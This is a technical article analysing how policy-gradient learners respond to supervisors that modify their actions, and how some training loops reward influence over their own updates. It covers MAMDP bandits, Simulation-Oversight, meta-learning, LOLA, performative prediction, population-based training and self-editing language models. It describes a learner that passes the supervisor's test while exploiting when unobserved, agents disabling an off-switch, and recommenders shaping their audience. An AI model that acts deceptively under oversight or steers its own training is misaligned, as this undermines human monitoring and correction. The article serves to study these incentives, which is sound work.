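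*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) makes the same substitution for probabilistic shields, replacing the policy in the gradient with the shielded policy. Because the shield's safety estimates may be uncertain, some unsafe actions can still get through, and the corrected gradient may encourage them if they earn high reward. The method therefore adds a second term, $-\log P(\text{safe} \mid s)$ under the shielded policy, which penalises policies that are risky by the shield's estimates.

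For continuous actions such as steering angles, a safeguard often moves an unsafe action to a nearby safe one. If the safeguard and the environment are both differentiable, training can backpropagate the reward's gradient through them. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this. Its gradient contains the factor $\partial a_s / \partial a$, the rate at which the safe action changes with the proposed one. If a safeguard clips every steering angle above 10 degrees to 10, this factor is zero at a proposed angle of 15 degrees, so the policy gets no signal to propose a smaller angle.

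The subtitle of *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes the choice as safeguarding "the Policy or the Environment". Treating the safeguard as part of the policy requires a formula for the safeguard to compute the gradient. REINFORCE can treat the safeguard as part of the environment and needs no formula, provided the data contains the intended action and the safeguard responds only to that action and the state. A human supervisor who inspects the policy before deciding fits neither description well, because nobody can differentiate the supervisor's judgement and that judgement depends on more than the action and the state.

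### The inverting bandit

Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE in only one environment, the single-state problem with rewards of 1, 0 and −1 and $P_A(a \mid \pi)$ proportional to $e^{-3\pi(a)}$. Researchers call a single-state problem a *bandit* and its actions *arms*.

The supervisor's rule specifies how often each arm is executed, but not how the executed arm depends on the one the policy sampled. If the supervisor draws the executed arm independently of the sampled arm, the reward is also independent of the sampled arm. A REINFORCE learner that records sampled arms would then have an average update of zero at every policy and would change only through sampling noise. The interesting case is a learner that records executed arms.

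Start from the uniform policy, where every arm has probability 1/3 and the average reward is 0. The formula for $u_j$ gives an average update of

$$u = \left(\tfrac{1}{3},\; 0,\; -\tfrac{1}{3}\right).$$

This looks sensible, since it raises the best arm and lowers the worst. But raising the first arm's probability makes the supervisor execute it less. Differentiating the average reward $J$ through the rule gives

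$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \pi(j)} = -3\,P_A(j)\,(r_j - J),$$

which equals $(-1, 0, 1)$ at the uniform policy. Converting this to the entries $\nu_j$ multiplies it by 1/3, so the true gradient is

$$\nabla J = \left(-\tfrac{1}{3},\; 0,\; \tfrac{1}{3}\right).$$

REINFORCE's average update points in exactly the opposite direction, so no step size or amount of data can fix it.

Without a baseline, small average steps from the uniform policy lead to a policy that always chooses the first arm. The supervisor then executes the first arm only 2.4% of the time and each of the other two 48.8% of the time. The policy stays there because of the penalties on the third arm. Each penalty lowers the third arm's entry and raises the other entries in proportion to their current probabilities, so nearly all of the increase goes to the first arm, even though it is rarely executed. The policy earns −0.46,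 the same as Q-learning.

Now use the average reward as a baseline, which is a common choice for reducing noise. The average update becomes

$$u_j = P_A(j)\,(r_j - J).$$

This is −1/3 times the derivative of $J$ with respect to $\pi(j)$. A small average step therefore cannot raise the return at any policy, and when the learner starts from the uniform policy, its return falls steadily. It converges near $(0.67, 0.33, 0)$, where it earns −0.58, the lowest average reward any policy can get in this environment. The second arm keeps some probability because its reward of 0 is better than the average, and the supervisor executes it more often than the first arm.

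The published result is different from both:

| Learner | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 | Average reward | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.46 | Published |
| Evolution strategy | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.55 | Published |
| REINFORCE | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.00 | −0.54 | Published |
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.46 | Calculated |
| REINFORCE, average-reward baseline | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.00 | −0.58 | Calculated |

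All three versions of REINFORCE abandon the third arm and earn less than zero, so the experiment matches the calculation in direction but not in endpoint. A different constant baseline can't explain the gap. For 0.51 and 0.49 to balance, the baseline would have to be below −3, although no reward is lower than −1, and then the third arm's probability would grow instead of disappearing.

The published probabilities are averages over the final policies of 100 runs, so about half the runs may have ended on the first arm and half on the second. The reward column is some evidence against such a split. A policy that always picks the second arm earns 0, so the split would average about −0.24, while the published reward is −0.54, which is what a single policy of $(0.51, 0.49, 0)$ earns. But computing the reward from the averaged probabilities would also give −0.54, even if the runs were split, and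 the table's caption fits either method.

The even split remains unexplained, and Langlois and Everitt leave it to future work. Their appendix lists the settings of the other four learners but not those of REINFORCE, so it doesn't show whether REINFORCE used a baseline or how large its steps were. Their published code, *MAMDP Experiments*, includes commands for reproducing the results in the other three environments but not the bandit. The argument that REINFORCE can move against the true gradient follows from the update rule, so it doesn't depend on the reason for the split, but the experiment shouldn't count as a precise confirmation of it.

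### What REINFORCE would do in Simulation-Oversight

In Simulation-Oversight, a supervisor forces the agent to abort in Real if a simulated copy of its policy exploits in Sim. Langlois and Everitt did not run REINFORCE there, but its outcome follows from the update rule, assuming a tabular policy with separate entries for each state, small steps and a uniform starting policy.

In Sim, nobody modifies the action, and the episode ends immediately. Exploit earns a reward of 1 and Complete earns 0, so REINFORCE raises the probability of Exploit towards 1. The forced aborts that this causes in Real happen in other episodes, which contain no decision made in Sim, so REINFORCE doesn't penalize Exploit in Sim for them.

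In Choice, nobody modifies the action either, but the return includes whatever happens next. Let $x$ be the probability of Exploit in Sim, and suppose the policy always exploits in Real and never aborts voluntarily. Reaching Real is then worth $3(1-x) - 3x = 3 - 6x$ on average, and reaching Sim is worth $x$. Real is better when $x$ is below 3/7, or about 43%. The learner may therefore favour Real early on. As exploiting in Sim becomes more common, Real gets worse, and the learner switches to Sim.

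In Real, Exploit's reward is 1 higher than Complete's whenever the supervisor lets the agent act, so if the two actions start out equally likely, Exploit becomes the more likely one. This holds for both ways of recording actions, although the learning signal is weak when the supervisor almost always forces an abort.

The predicted policy is to choose Sim and exploit everywhere, with an average reward of 0.6, and Empirical Sarsa learned the same policy. REINFORCE takes future interference into account when it chooses where to go, but it doesn't learn to look harmless in Sim. By the same reasoning, it should press the button in Off-Switch and avoid the whisky in Whisky-Gold, because the important decision in each comes before any modification and the return for that decision includes the later damage. Nobody appears to have tested plain REINFORCE on these tasks. The closest evidence comes from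 the original gridworld experiments, where A2C, a policy-gradient method with a critic, learned to press the button.

Following the true gradient would lead to a different policy. At the uniform policy, REINFORCE's average update to the entry for Exploit in Sim is +0.19, but the true gradient is −0.09 because it also includes the reward lost to additional forced aborts in Real. An aborted visit to Real earns −3, while a free visit earns an average of 2/3 under the uniform policy.

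### Recording the supervisor's test

Suppose the developers add the supervisor's test to the training data as a step of the episode, with Sim as the state, the simulated policy's action as the action, and the reward that followed in Real as the return. They might do this for an innocent reason, such as wanting the agent to learn from failed tests not to exploit.

Exploit in the test is now followed by −3, and any other action by whatever the agent earns in Real. At the uniform policy, the additional step contributes −0.27 to the average update for Exploit in Sim, which changes the total from +0.19 to −0.09. This is exactly the true gradient. In this environment, the supervisor's rule depends on the policy only through the sampled test action, so once that action is in the data with its consequences, REINFORCE no longer leaves anything out. (The developers must not also record the forced abort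 as the policy's own choice in Real, since that would bring back the error from executed actions.)

From the uniform policy, training then lowers exploitation in Sim. This raises the expected reward for choosing Real, which gives the agent more reason to avoid exploiting in Sim. The learner moves towards the evolution strategy's policy, which is to choose Real, complete the task when tested, and exploit when the supervisor lets it through. Its average reward approaches 2.7. The penalty for failing the test applies only to the table's entry for Exploit in Sim, so it doesn't discourage Exploit in Real, which earns the highest reward available.

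Both versions use the same supervisor, reward function and algorithm. REINFORCE exploits openly and gets caught when the test is left out of the data, but learns to deceive the supervisor when the test is included. The test and its consequence belong to the same episode, so it learns this without any credit being assigned across updates.

The result also depends on the starting policy. If the agent already chooses Sim and exploits everywhere, its reward is 0.6. If it only switched to completing the task in Sim, its reward would fall to 0.3, and if it only switched to choosing Real, its reward would fall to −2.6. The reward increases only if the agent makes both changes together, which gives the deceptive policy, so even the full gradient keeps the agent at its starting policy.

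## The part of the gradient that would reward influence over updates

In a modified-action Markov decision process (MAMDP), where a supervisor can change the agent's actions, REINFORCE leaves out the effect of the policy's parameters on the supervisor's rule. A training algorithm also intervenes between the policy and what happens next, but it changes the parameters instead of a single action. The same kind of calculation gives a term that would credit behaviour for its effect on parameter updates, and ordinary policy gradients leave this term out.

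### Differentiating through an update

In one round of training, the policy with parameters $\theta_0$ produces data $D_0$ with probability $p(D_0 \mid \theta_0)$, and the algorithm computes

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 + \alpha\, g(D_0, \theta_0).$$

The direction $g$ depends on $\theta_0$ as well as on the data because it contains the score. Let $J(\theta)$ again be the expected return. A learner trained to do well *after* the update would maximise the average of $J(\theta_1)$ over the data that could arise. The product rule splits the gradient of that average in two:

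$$\nabla_{\theta_0} \mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta_1)\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(I + \alpha \frac{\partial g}{\partial \theta_0}\Big)^{\top} \nabla J(\theta_1)\Big]}_{\text{pathwise term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta_1)\, \nabla \log p(D_0 \mid \theta_0)\big]}_{\text{update-influence term}}$$

The pathwise term holds the recorded data fixed and measures how the new policy's return would change if the same update had started from slightly different parameters. The update-influence term raises the probability of data that leads to a good policy, and is the only part of the gradient that rewards behaviour for influencing the update.

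REINFORCE's average update for a single episode, $\mathbb{E}\big[G(D_0)\, \nabla \log p(D_0 \mid \theta_0)\big]$, resembles the update-influence term, but it multiplies the score by the old policy's return instead of the new policy's return, $J(\theta_1)$. In the next round, REINFORCE estimates $\nabla J(\theta_1)$ from new data and credits only the actions in that data, not the actions in $D_0$ that produced $\theta_1$. When $\alpha = 0$, the pathwise term becomes $\nabla J(\theta_0)$ and the update-influence term vanishes because the average score is zero, so the full formula reduces to the ordinary gradient.

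For a given return, REINFORCE gives an action the same expected update whether or not the action improves later policies, so it hides the incentive to influence updates. This holds only if every return in the data ends before the update and includes no estimate of later rewards.

### A two-action example

Suppose a policy chooses between action 1, which pays 1, and action 2, which pays 0. It has one parameter $\theta$ and chooses action 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Training starts at $\theta_0 = 0$, where both actions have probability 0.5, and each update uses one recorded action and a step size of $\alpha = 1$. (The numbers here follow from the update rule and are not published results.)

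If the policy takes action 1, the score is 0.5 and the reward is 1, so $\theta_1 = 0.5$ and the probability of action 1 rises to 0.622. If it takes action 2, the reward of 0 leaves the parameter unchanged. The ordinary gradient is

$$0.5\,(0.5 \times 1) + 0.5\,(-0.5 \times 0) = 0.25,$$

and the update-influence term is

$$0.5\,(0.5 \times 0.622) + 0.5\,(-0.5 \times 0.5) \approx 0.031.$$

Both favour action 1, but for different reasons. The ordinary gradient favours it because it pays more, while the update-influence term favours it because the algorithm learns something from it. Subtracting a constant from both rewards separates the two:

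| Reward for action 1 | Reward for action 2 | Ordinary gradient | Update-influence term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.25 | −0.031 |

With rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, either action moves the parameter to 0.25, so the choice of action doesn't affect the update. With rewards of 0 and −1, only action 2 causes an update, and that update improves the policy, so the update-influence term favours action 2 even though its reward is lower.

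So a learner with this term wouldn't automatically resist training. As long as updates raise the return, the term favours behaviour that makes them more effective. It favours avoiding an update only if the update would lower later return, as REINFORCE's average updates do in the inverting bandit.

### Small steps and long training

For small steps, $J(\theta_1)$ is approximately $J(\theta_0) + \alpha\, g \cdot \nabla J(\theta_0)$. The constant $J(\theta_0)$ drops out because the average score is zero, which leaves

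$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[(g \cdot \nabla J(\theta_0))\, \nabla \log p(D_0 \mid \theta_0)\big].$$

The update-influence term is therefore proportional to the step size. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0, it is about $0.031\alpha$, which at $\alpha = 0.01$ is about 1/800 of the ordinary gradient. Averaging the update over $N$ recorded actions doesn't shrink the term, because each action has $1/N$ of the effect but there are $N$ of them.

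These figures count only the return right after one update, but the change carries over to later policies. Suppose the objective were the total reward over all of training. Taking action 1 in the first round moves the parameter by $0.5\alpha$, taking action 2 doesn't move it, and the average update is $0.25\alpha$, so action 1 puts the learner two average updates ahead of action 2. Because training raises the average reward from 0.5 to 1, each update of lead adds 0.5 to the total reward. Two updates add 1, which equals the immediate reward for action 1.

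Summed over all later rounds, the update-influence term is therefore about 0.25 for any small step size, the same as the ordinary gradient. Smaller steps reduce the benefit per round but spread it over more rounds. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the first 490 or so rounds contribute half of this total. In this example, the head start eventually stops mattering because every run ends up choosing action 1. If an early difference led to permanently different policies, the sum would keep growing with the length of training.

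### Meta-learning methods that add the term

Some researchers want this credit. In *meta-reinforcement learning*, they train a policy on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a method from 2017, looks for starting parameters from which one or a few policy-gradient steps give a good policy. The starting policy collects the data for those steps, so it helps if that policy explores in a way that reveals which task it faces.

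Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, point out that directly optimising the usual objective gives the starting policy no credit for useful exploration. They write the return after the update as an average over the data collected before and after it. Differentiating this average gives MAML's pathwise term plus a second term, the score of the early data multiplied by the later return. This second term is the update-influence term, and it does not include the reward earned in the early episodes. They call the resulting algorithm E-MAML.

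Stadie and colleagues tested E-MAML in Krazy World, a grid whose colours, tile types and rules change from task to task, so an agent must first find out which squares give reward and which kill it. E-MAML learned faster than MAML but reached similar final performance. They hoped the term E-MAML adds to MAML's gradient would make the policy explore more, but they describe that interpretation as an open question.

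Rothfuss, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *ProMP*, found that the original MAML code gave no credit to behaviour before the update, although the mathematical objective included it. The code's automatic differentiation treated the recorded actions as fixed, so it captured how different parameters would change the update for the same actions, but not how they would change the actions themselves. The computed update therefore lacked an incentive that the designers wanted.

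Their own version credits an early episode $\tau$ by how well its update direction matches the direction that would improve the policy after the update:

$$\alpha\, \nabla \log \pi_{\theta}(\tau)\, \Big[ \big(R(\tau)\, \nabla \log \pi_{\theta}(\tau)\big) \cdot \big(R(\tau')\, \nabla \log \pi_{\theta'}(\tau')\big) \Big]$$

Here $\tau'$ is an episode from the updated policy $\pi_{\theta'}$, and $R$ is the return. This has the same form as the small-step approximation above. E-MAML instead multiplies the score by the whole later return, most of which the early episode did not cause. That part cancels only on average, so it adds noise.

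In one experiment, an agent on a flat surface had three updates to find the right one of four corners, and it received a reward only when it got close to that corner. Rothfuss and colleagues compared three methods that used the same outer optimiser but credited early behaviour differently. MAML gave early behaviour no credit, and its agent neither learned to search nor solved the task. E-MAML's agent wandered along long, random paths and slightly missed the target after adapting. The third method assigned credit more precisely, and its agent visited all four corners in a consistent pattern and then solved the task. On simulated walking and running tasks, however, E-MAML did no better than MAML, so including a term that credits early behaviour doesn't guarantee that the learner can use it.

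Training can also use the update-influence term alone. *Credit Assignment with Meta-Policy Gradient for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures how much the return rises after training on a batch of data, and multiplies this gain by the data's score (the gradient of its log-probability). The other networks stay fixed during this step, so there is no pathwise term. Outer loops, such as those in population-based training or the training of self-adapting language models, can reward influence over updates without computing this gradient, because they compare results after the updates.

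### Influencing another learner's updates

When several agents learn together, one agent's behaviour also becomes training data for the others. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), known as LOLA, trains an agent to do well after its *opponent's* next update. If $V^1$ is the agent's expected return, it maximises

$$V^1(\theta^1,\; \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2),$$

where $\Delta\theta^2$ is the step that an ordinary policy-gradient learner would take in the opponent's place. This step depends on the agent's own parameters $\theta^1$. Differentiating through it gives the agent credit for moving the opponent in a useful direction, although it gives no credit for influencing the agent's own next update.

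The best-known test is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more in any one round by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA as one of the first general learning methods to discover tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move. Defecting against tit-for-tat lowers a player's later rewards, which gives an opponent that follows its own gradient an incentive to learn to cooperate. But LOLA assumes that the opponent is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents play each other. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) shows that LOLA's correction can push agents away from an equilibrium where neither could gain by changing its policy alone.

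*A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2020) combines both kinds of influence in Meta-MAPG, which trains the starting policy to increase the agent's return after a chain of updates by all the agents. Its gradient has three terms. The "current policy" term multiplies the score of the first data by the later return, so it is the update-influence term, although Kim and colleagues describe it as the standard policy gradient. The "own learning" term is the pathwise effect through the agent's own updates, and the "peer learning" term does the same for the other agents' updates.

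They show why the peer term matters with a game in which each player chooses a number. The agent earns the product $xy$ of its own number $x$ and the opponent's number $y$, and the opponent earns $-xy$. Both take one gradient step, and only the result afterwards counts. For a concrete case, let $y$ start at 1 and let both use a step size of 0.5. The agent's number becomes $x + 0.5$ and the opponent's becomes $1 - 0.5x$, so the agent earns

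$$(x + 0.5)(1 - 0.5x).$$

The agent's return is highest at $x = 0.75$, where it is 0.78. If the agent treats the opponent's new number as something it can't affect, it will raise $x$ as long as that number is positive. It stops only at $x = 2$, where the opponent's number and the agent's return are both 0. It would have earned 0.5 by staying at $x = 0$. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with randomly drawn opponents, training without the peer term also made the agent's results worse.

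To compute the peer term, Meta-MAPG needs the other agents' parameters during training, or a model that approximates them. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) builds on this decomposition to steer groups of learners towards a particular equilibrium, and notes that ordinary policy gradients treat the other agents as fixed.

### Best for the data, or chosen for the data

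The missing credit can also change where long training ends up. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictive models that change the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If deploying a model with parameters $\theta$ leads to data from the distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, and $\ell$ measures the prediction error, there are two natural definitions of the best model:

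$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})}\, \ell(Z; \theta), \qquad \theta_{\mathrm{PO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z; \theta)$$

A *performatively stable* model, $\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}$, has the lowest error of any model on the data that $\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}$ induces. A *performatively optimal* model, $\theta_{\mathrm{PO}}$, has the lowest error when each model is measured on the data it induces itself.

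Their simplest example is a biased coin. A feature $X$ is either 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \theta X$, and the true probability is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$, so a more extreme prediction makes the coin more biased. With squared error, the stable model is $\theta_{\mathrm{PS}} = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one is $\theta_{\mathrm{PO}} = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

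If $\mu = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the stable model predicts heads with a probability of 64.3% when $X = 1$, and the coin lands heads 64.3% of the time. The optimal model predicts 75%, but the coin then lands heads only 67.5% of the time. The exaggerated prediction makes the coin more predictable, which gives the optimal model a lower average error than the stable model (0.225 compared with 0.230).

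Ordinary retraining approaches a stable value of $\theta = 0.143$, not the exaggerating model's optimal value of 0.25. Each round fits the model to data collected under the previous model, so $\theta$ goes from 0 to 0.1, 0.13 and 0.139. If training starts at 0.25, the next round moves it back to 0.175. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the error function is smooth and strongly convex and the data doesn't react too strongly to the model. Without these conditions, it may not converge.

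A stable model still affects its data and can perform badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case where methods that search for stable models converge to the one with the highest error on the data it induces. Developers would not notice this from that data alone, because a stable model already fits it best. In the coin example, they could detect the optimal model's exaggeration by comparing its predictions with the results.

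*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the same two definitions to policies whose deployment changes the environment's rewards and transitions. Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, derive the gradient for the optimal policy:

$$\nabla V = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big( A_t \big( \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + \nabla \log P_{\pi}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) \big) + \nabla r_{\pi}(s_t, a_t) \Big)\Big]$$

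$A_t$ is the advantage, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average. The terms with $P_\pi$ and $r_\pi$ credit the policy for how the environment's transitions and rewards respond to it. An ordinary policy gradient contains only the $\nabla \log \pi$ part. In line with this, *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas et al., 2025) proves that, in one class of multi-agent problems, agents using ordinary policy gradients approach a stable equilibrium to within some error.

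Basu and colleagues compared their algorithm with two that look for stable policies, using 20 random seeds in a small gridworld. After 1,000 iterations, theirs reached a value of about 18, while one of the others stayed near 0 and the other did not improve notably. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than the paper's claim of convergence to optimal policies, because it allows a remaining gap on the order of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is also the order of the largest possible difference between any two policies. Using the algorithm also requires knowing how the transitions and rewards change with the policy's parameters, which developers rarely know outside a simulation.

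*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) instead estimates the gradient from the values of nearby policies. It proves that this method reaches the optimal policy in polynomial time if a regularisation term in the objective is strong enough to outweigh the environment's response. Like an evolution strategy, the method scores whole policies by their results, so its gradient estimate includes the effect of the environment's response without requiring a formula for it.

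## Experiments in which an outer loop rewards influence over later updates

An *outer loop* scores learners after they have trained for a while, then keeps or reinforces the ones that did well. The ordinary updates during that training form the *inner loop*. Krueger and colleagues tested whether adding an outer loop can reveal an incentive that stays hidden with the inner loop alone.

### A dilemma against one's past self

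Their main test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent's opponent is its own previous action. At each step the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did one step earlier:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting gives the agent 1/2 more immediate reward than cooperating, whatever it did before. Cooperating raises the next reward by 1, so an agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −1/2.

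The agent cannot see its previous action, and its policy has one parameter, which sets the probability $p$ of defecting. The inner loop is REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0, so it counts only immediate reward, which is 1/2 higher for defecting. Its expected update therefore raises $p$. But the average reward of a fixed policy is $-p/2$, so raising $p$ lowers long-run reward.

A learner passes Krueger and colleagues' test if it defects and fails if it mostly cooperates, because a myopic learner is meant to ignore later benefits. The benefit of cooperating reaches the learner through the environment, which carries over from one update to the next. The test therefore shows whether training credits an action for benefits that arrive after the next update, but it does not involve a learner deliberately shaping its own parameters.

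A supervised version replaces the rewards with prediction errors. At each step, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best current prediction for each is 0. If it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the variance of the first drops from $\sigma^2$ to zero at the next step. Always predicting slightly more than 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the second number and removes $\sigma^2$ from the error on the first. This strategy lowers the total error in the long run if $\sigma^2$ is greater than 0.25, but gradient descent on the current error doesn't favor it.

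Without an outer loop, REINFORCE and the supervised learner almost always passed.

### What population-based training changes

Population-based training (PBT) tunes settings such as the learning rate while several learners train in parallel. After every interval of $T$ steps, it ranks the learners and overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, including their parameters. It then randomly changes every learner's settings. In these tests, PBT ranked learners by their reward or error on the last step of the interval. The inner loop and the rewards stayed the same.

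Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners. With large populations and short intervals between PBT selections, the learners often cooperated, and in the supervised test they often made the distorted prediction. A larger population is more likely to contain a learner that cooperates unusually often, which PBT can then copy. With shorter intervals, the outer loop selects more often, and REINFORCE has fewer steps between selections to train the copies back towards defection.

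To see how selection can do this, suppose a simplified population has five learners with fixed actions, four defectors and one cooperator, and $T = 2$. On the second step of the interval, each defector gets −1/2, while the cooperator gets 0 because it also cooperated on the previous step. PBT ranks the learners by this one reward, which includes the effect of their earlier action, and copies the cooperator over one of the defectors. The same thing happens after each interval until all five cooperate.

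This can't explain why PBT also produced cooperation at $T = 1$, where no earlier step falls within the interval. Krueger and colleagues suggest that PBT also exploits a correlation between a learner's policy and the state of its environment. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, so it tends to start from a better position than a defector. PBT then credits the current policy with an advantage created by the learner's past behaviour.

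They illustrate this with five cooperators, one of which switches to defecting. The defector gets 1/2, and PBT copies it over a second learner. On the next step, the new defector gets 1/2, but the original one now gets −1/2. Krueger and colleagues say that the cycle then repeats. But if we continue with their reward table and no inner loop, both defectors get −1/2 on the third step, while the cooperators get 0. PBT starts replacing the defectors, and after the fifth step everyone cooperates again. A lone cooperator among defectors gets −1, and PBT overwrites it immediately. At $T = 1$, selection in this small example preserves cooperation that is already common but can't spread it from a single learner. The actual experiments start from mixed, random policies.

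Two control experiments distinguish between the explanations. An outer loop that uses REINFORCE to increase total reward over the last $T$ steps produced cooperation only when $T$ was greater than 1, as expected if the longer time scale causes cooperation. A myopic Q-learner with no outer loop, whose value estimates can reflect the correlation, also cooperated in some runs. So scoring learners on a single step isn't enough to make an outer loop safe.

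### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, trains $N$ learners in $N$ copies of the environment and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. Cooperating then lowers an agent's own reward and raises the reward of whichever competitor arrives next, so PBT becomes less likely to select the cooperator. If $N$ is greater than the number of steps between PBT's selections, no learner returns to the same copy before the next selection.

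In both unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its level without an outer loop, except in small populations with short intervals. With ten learners and $T = 1$, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

It did not work in a simulated news site, where a small neural network predicts which type of article a visitor will click. The simulation has ten types of visitor and ten types of article. Visitors who like the top article come back more often, and everyone becomes more interested in the topics they see. Population-based training (PBT) trained 20 recommenders, copying the more accurate ones every ten steps. Recommenders trained with PBT became accurate faster than the same recommenders without it, and their audience and its interests also changed faster.

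Some of that change happens with any recommender, because the researchers built it into the simulation. Better recommenders might also cause more change just because they show people what they like. To allow for this, Krueger and colleagues compared the two groups at equal accuracy. PBT recommenders caused less change than the others below 60% accuracy and more above it. This fits the idea that only fairly good recommenders can benefit from shaping their audience. The result is weaker evidence than the unit tests, where the researchers know exactly which behaviour gives the long-term benefit.

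Context swapping had no clear effect on the changes under PBT, and without PBT it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this simulation because each copy of the site develops its own audience, so a recommender that moves between copies faces a different prediction task each time. Swapping works when the copies stay similar enough for one policy to suit them all, but a learner that changes its environment tends to make them diverge.

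### Language models that write their own training data

The outer loop in these experiments reveals an incentive that developers wanted to hide, but some developers of language models build an outer loop to create one. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) introduces SEAL, which trains a model to write data for its own fine-tuning. Given a context $C$, such as a passage of text, the model writes a *self-edit* $SE$, which might be a list of facts that follow from the passage or a choice of training settings. A copy of the model trains on the self-edit, which changes its parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. The copy then answers questions without seeing the passage, and its performance determines the reward $r$ for the self-edit.

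The outer loop changes the original model in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(SE \mid C)\,\big],$$

the score of the data multiplied by the performance of the model that trained on it. This is the update-influence term. The reward also depends directly on $\theta$, because the same self-edit may help one version of the model and not another. Zweiger and colleagues treat the reward as fixed when they compute the gradient, so the pathwise term drops out.

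Because of the same dependence, a self-edit that helped an earlier version of the model may no longer help the current one, so SEAL writes and tests new self-edits in each round. Training was unstable with PPO and with GRPO, another policy-gradient method for language models, so Zweiger and colleagues switched to a simpler procedure that samples several self-edits and fine-tunes the model on the successful ones.

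Their main experiment used a model with 7 billion parameters and passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. They trained the outer loop for two rounds, each with 50 passages and five self-edits per passage. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without seeing the passages, after fine-tuning on one passage or on 200 together:

| Data for fine-tuning | One passage | 200 passages |
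|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and self-edit, before outer-loop training | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and data written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and self-edit, after outer-loop training | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Comparing self-edits from before and after outer-loop training isolates the effect of the outer loop. Training improved results by 7.3 percentage points for single passages and 2.8 for 200 passages, although it had only rewarded updates on one passage at a time. Asking the model for longer self-edits also helped, but outer-loop training improved results by a similar margin on top of that, so the model learned more than just to write longer self-edits.

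A second experiment used puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. The model chose how to transform the example puzzles and which settings to use for fine-tuning. These self-edits led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before outer-loop training. The test set contained only eight puzzles with five self-edits each, so these figures are 29 and 8 successes out of 40. Zweiger and colleagues also chose puzzles that this small model could solve with good settings. The experiment shows that the outer loop can find such settings, but it provides little evidence about harder puzzles.

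SEAL rewards a self-edit only for its effect on the fine-tuned copy that the inner update produces. The outer loop then discards that copy and applies its own update to the original parameters $\theta$. The reward for a self-edit doesn't depend on what this outer update does to the model, so it would not favour a self-edit for making the model harder to change in later rounds.

The reward also measures performance only right after a single update. When Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits one after another and kept the changes, the model gradually forgot earlier passages. Including later performance in the reward might reduce this forgetting, but would take longer. Testing one self-edit already takes 30 to 45 seconds, so testing the 250 self-edits in a round one at a time takes two or three hours.

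### How much control the outer loop can teach

In SEAL, a human-written instruction tells the model what kind of data to write. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026) gives the model more freedom over its updates by letting it write this instruction and choose some of the training settings. The model's best result on SQuAD was 45.1%, compared with 50.3% for the strongest human-written instruction in the same set-up. Its instructions also quickly became similar. Showing it a record of its best and worst earlier attempts helped for a while, but could also make the instructions lose variety faster. Rewarding a model for influence over its updates doesn't guarantee that it will find better ways to use that influence than a person would.

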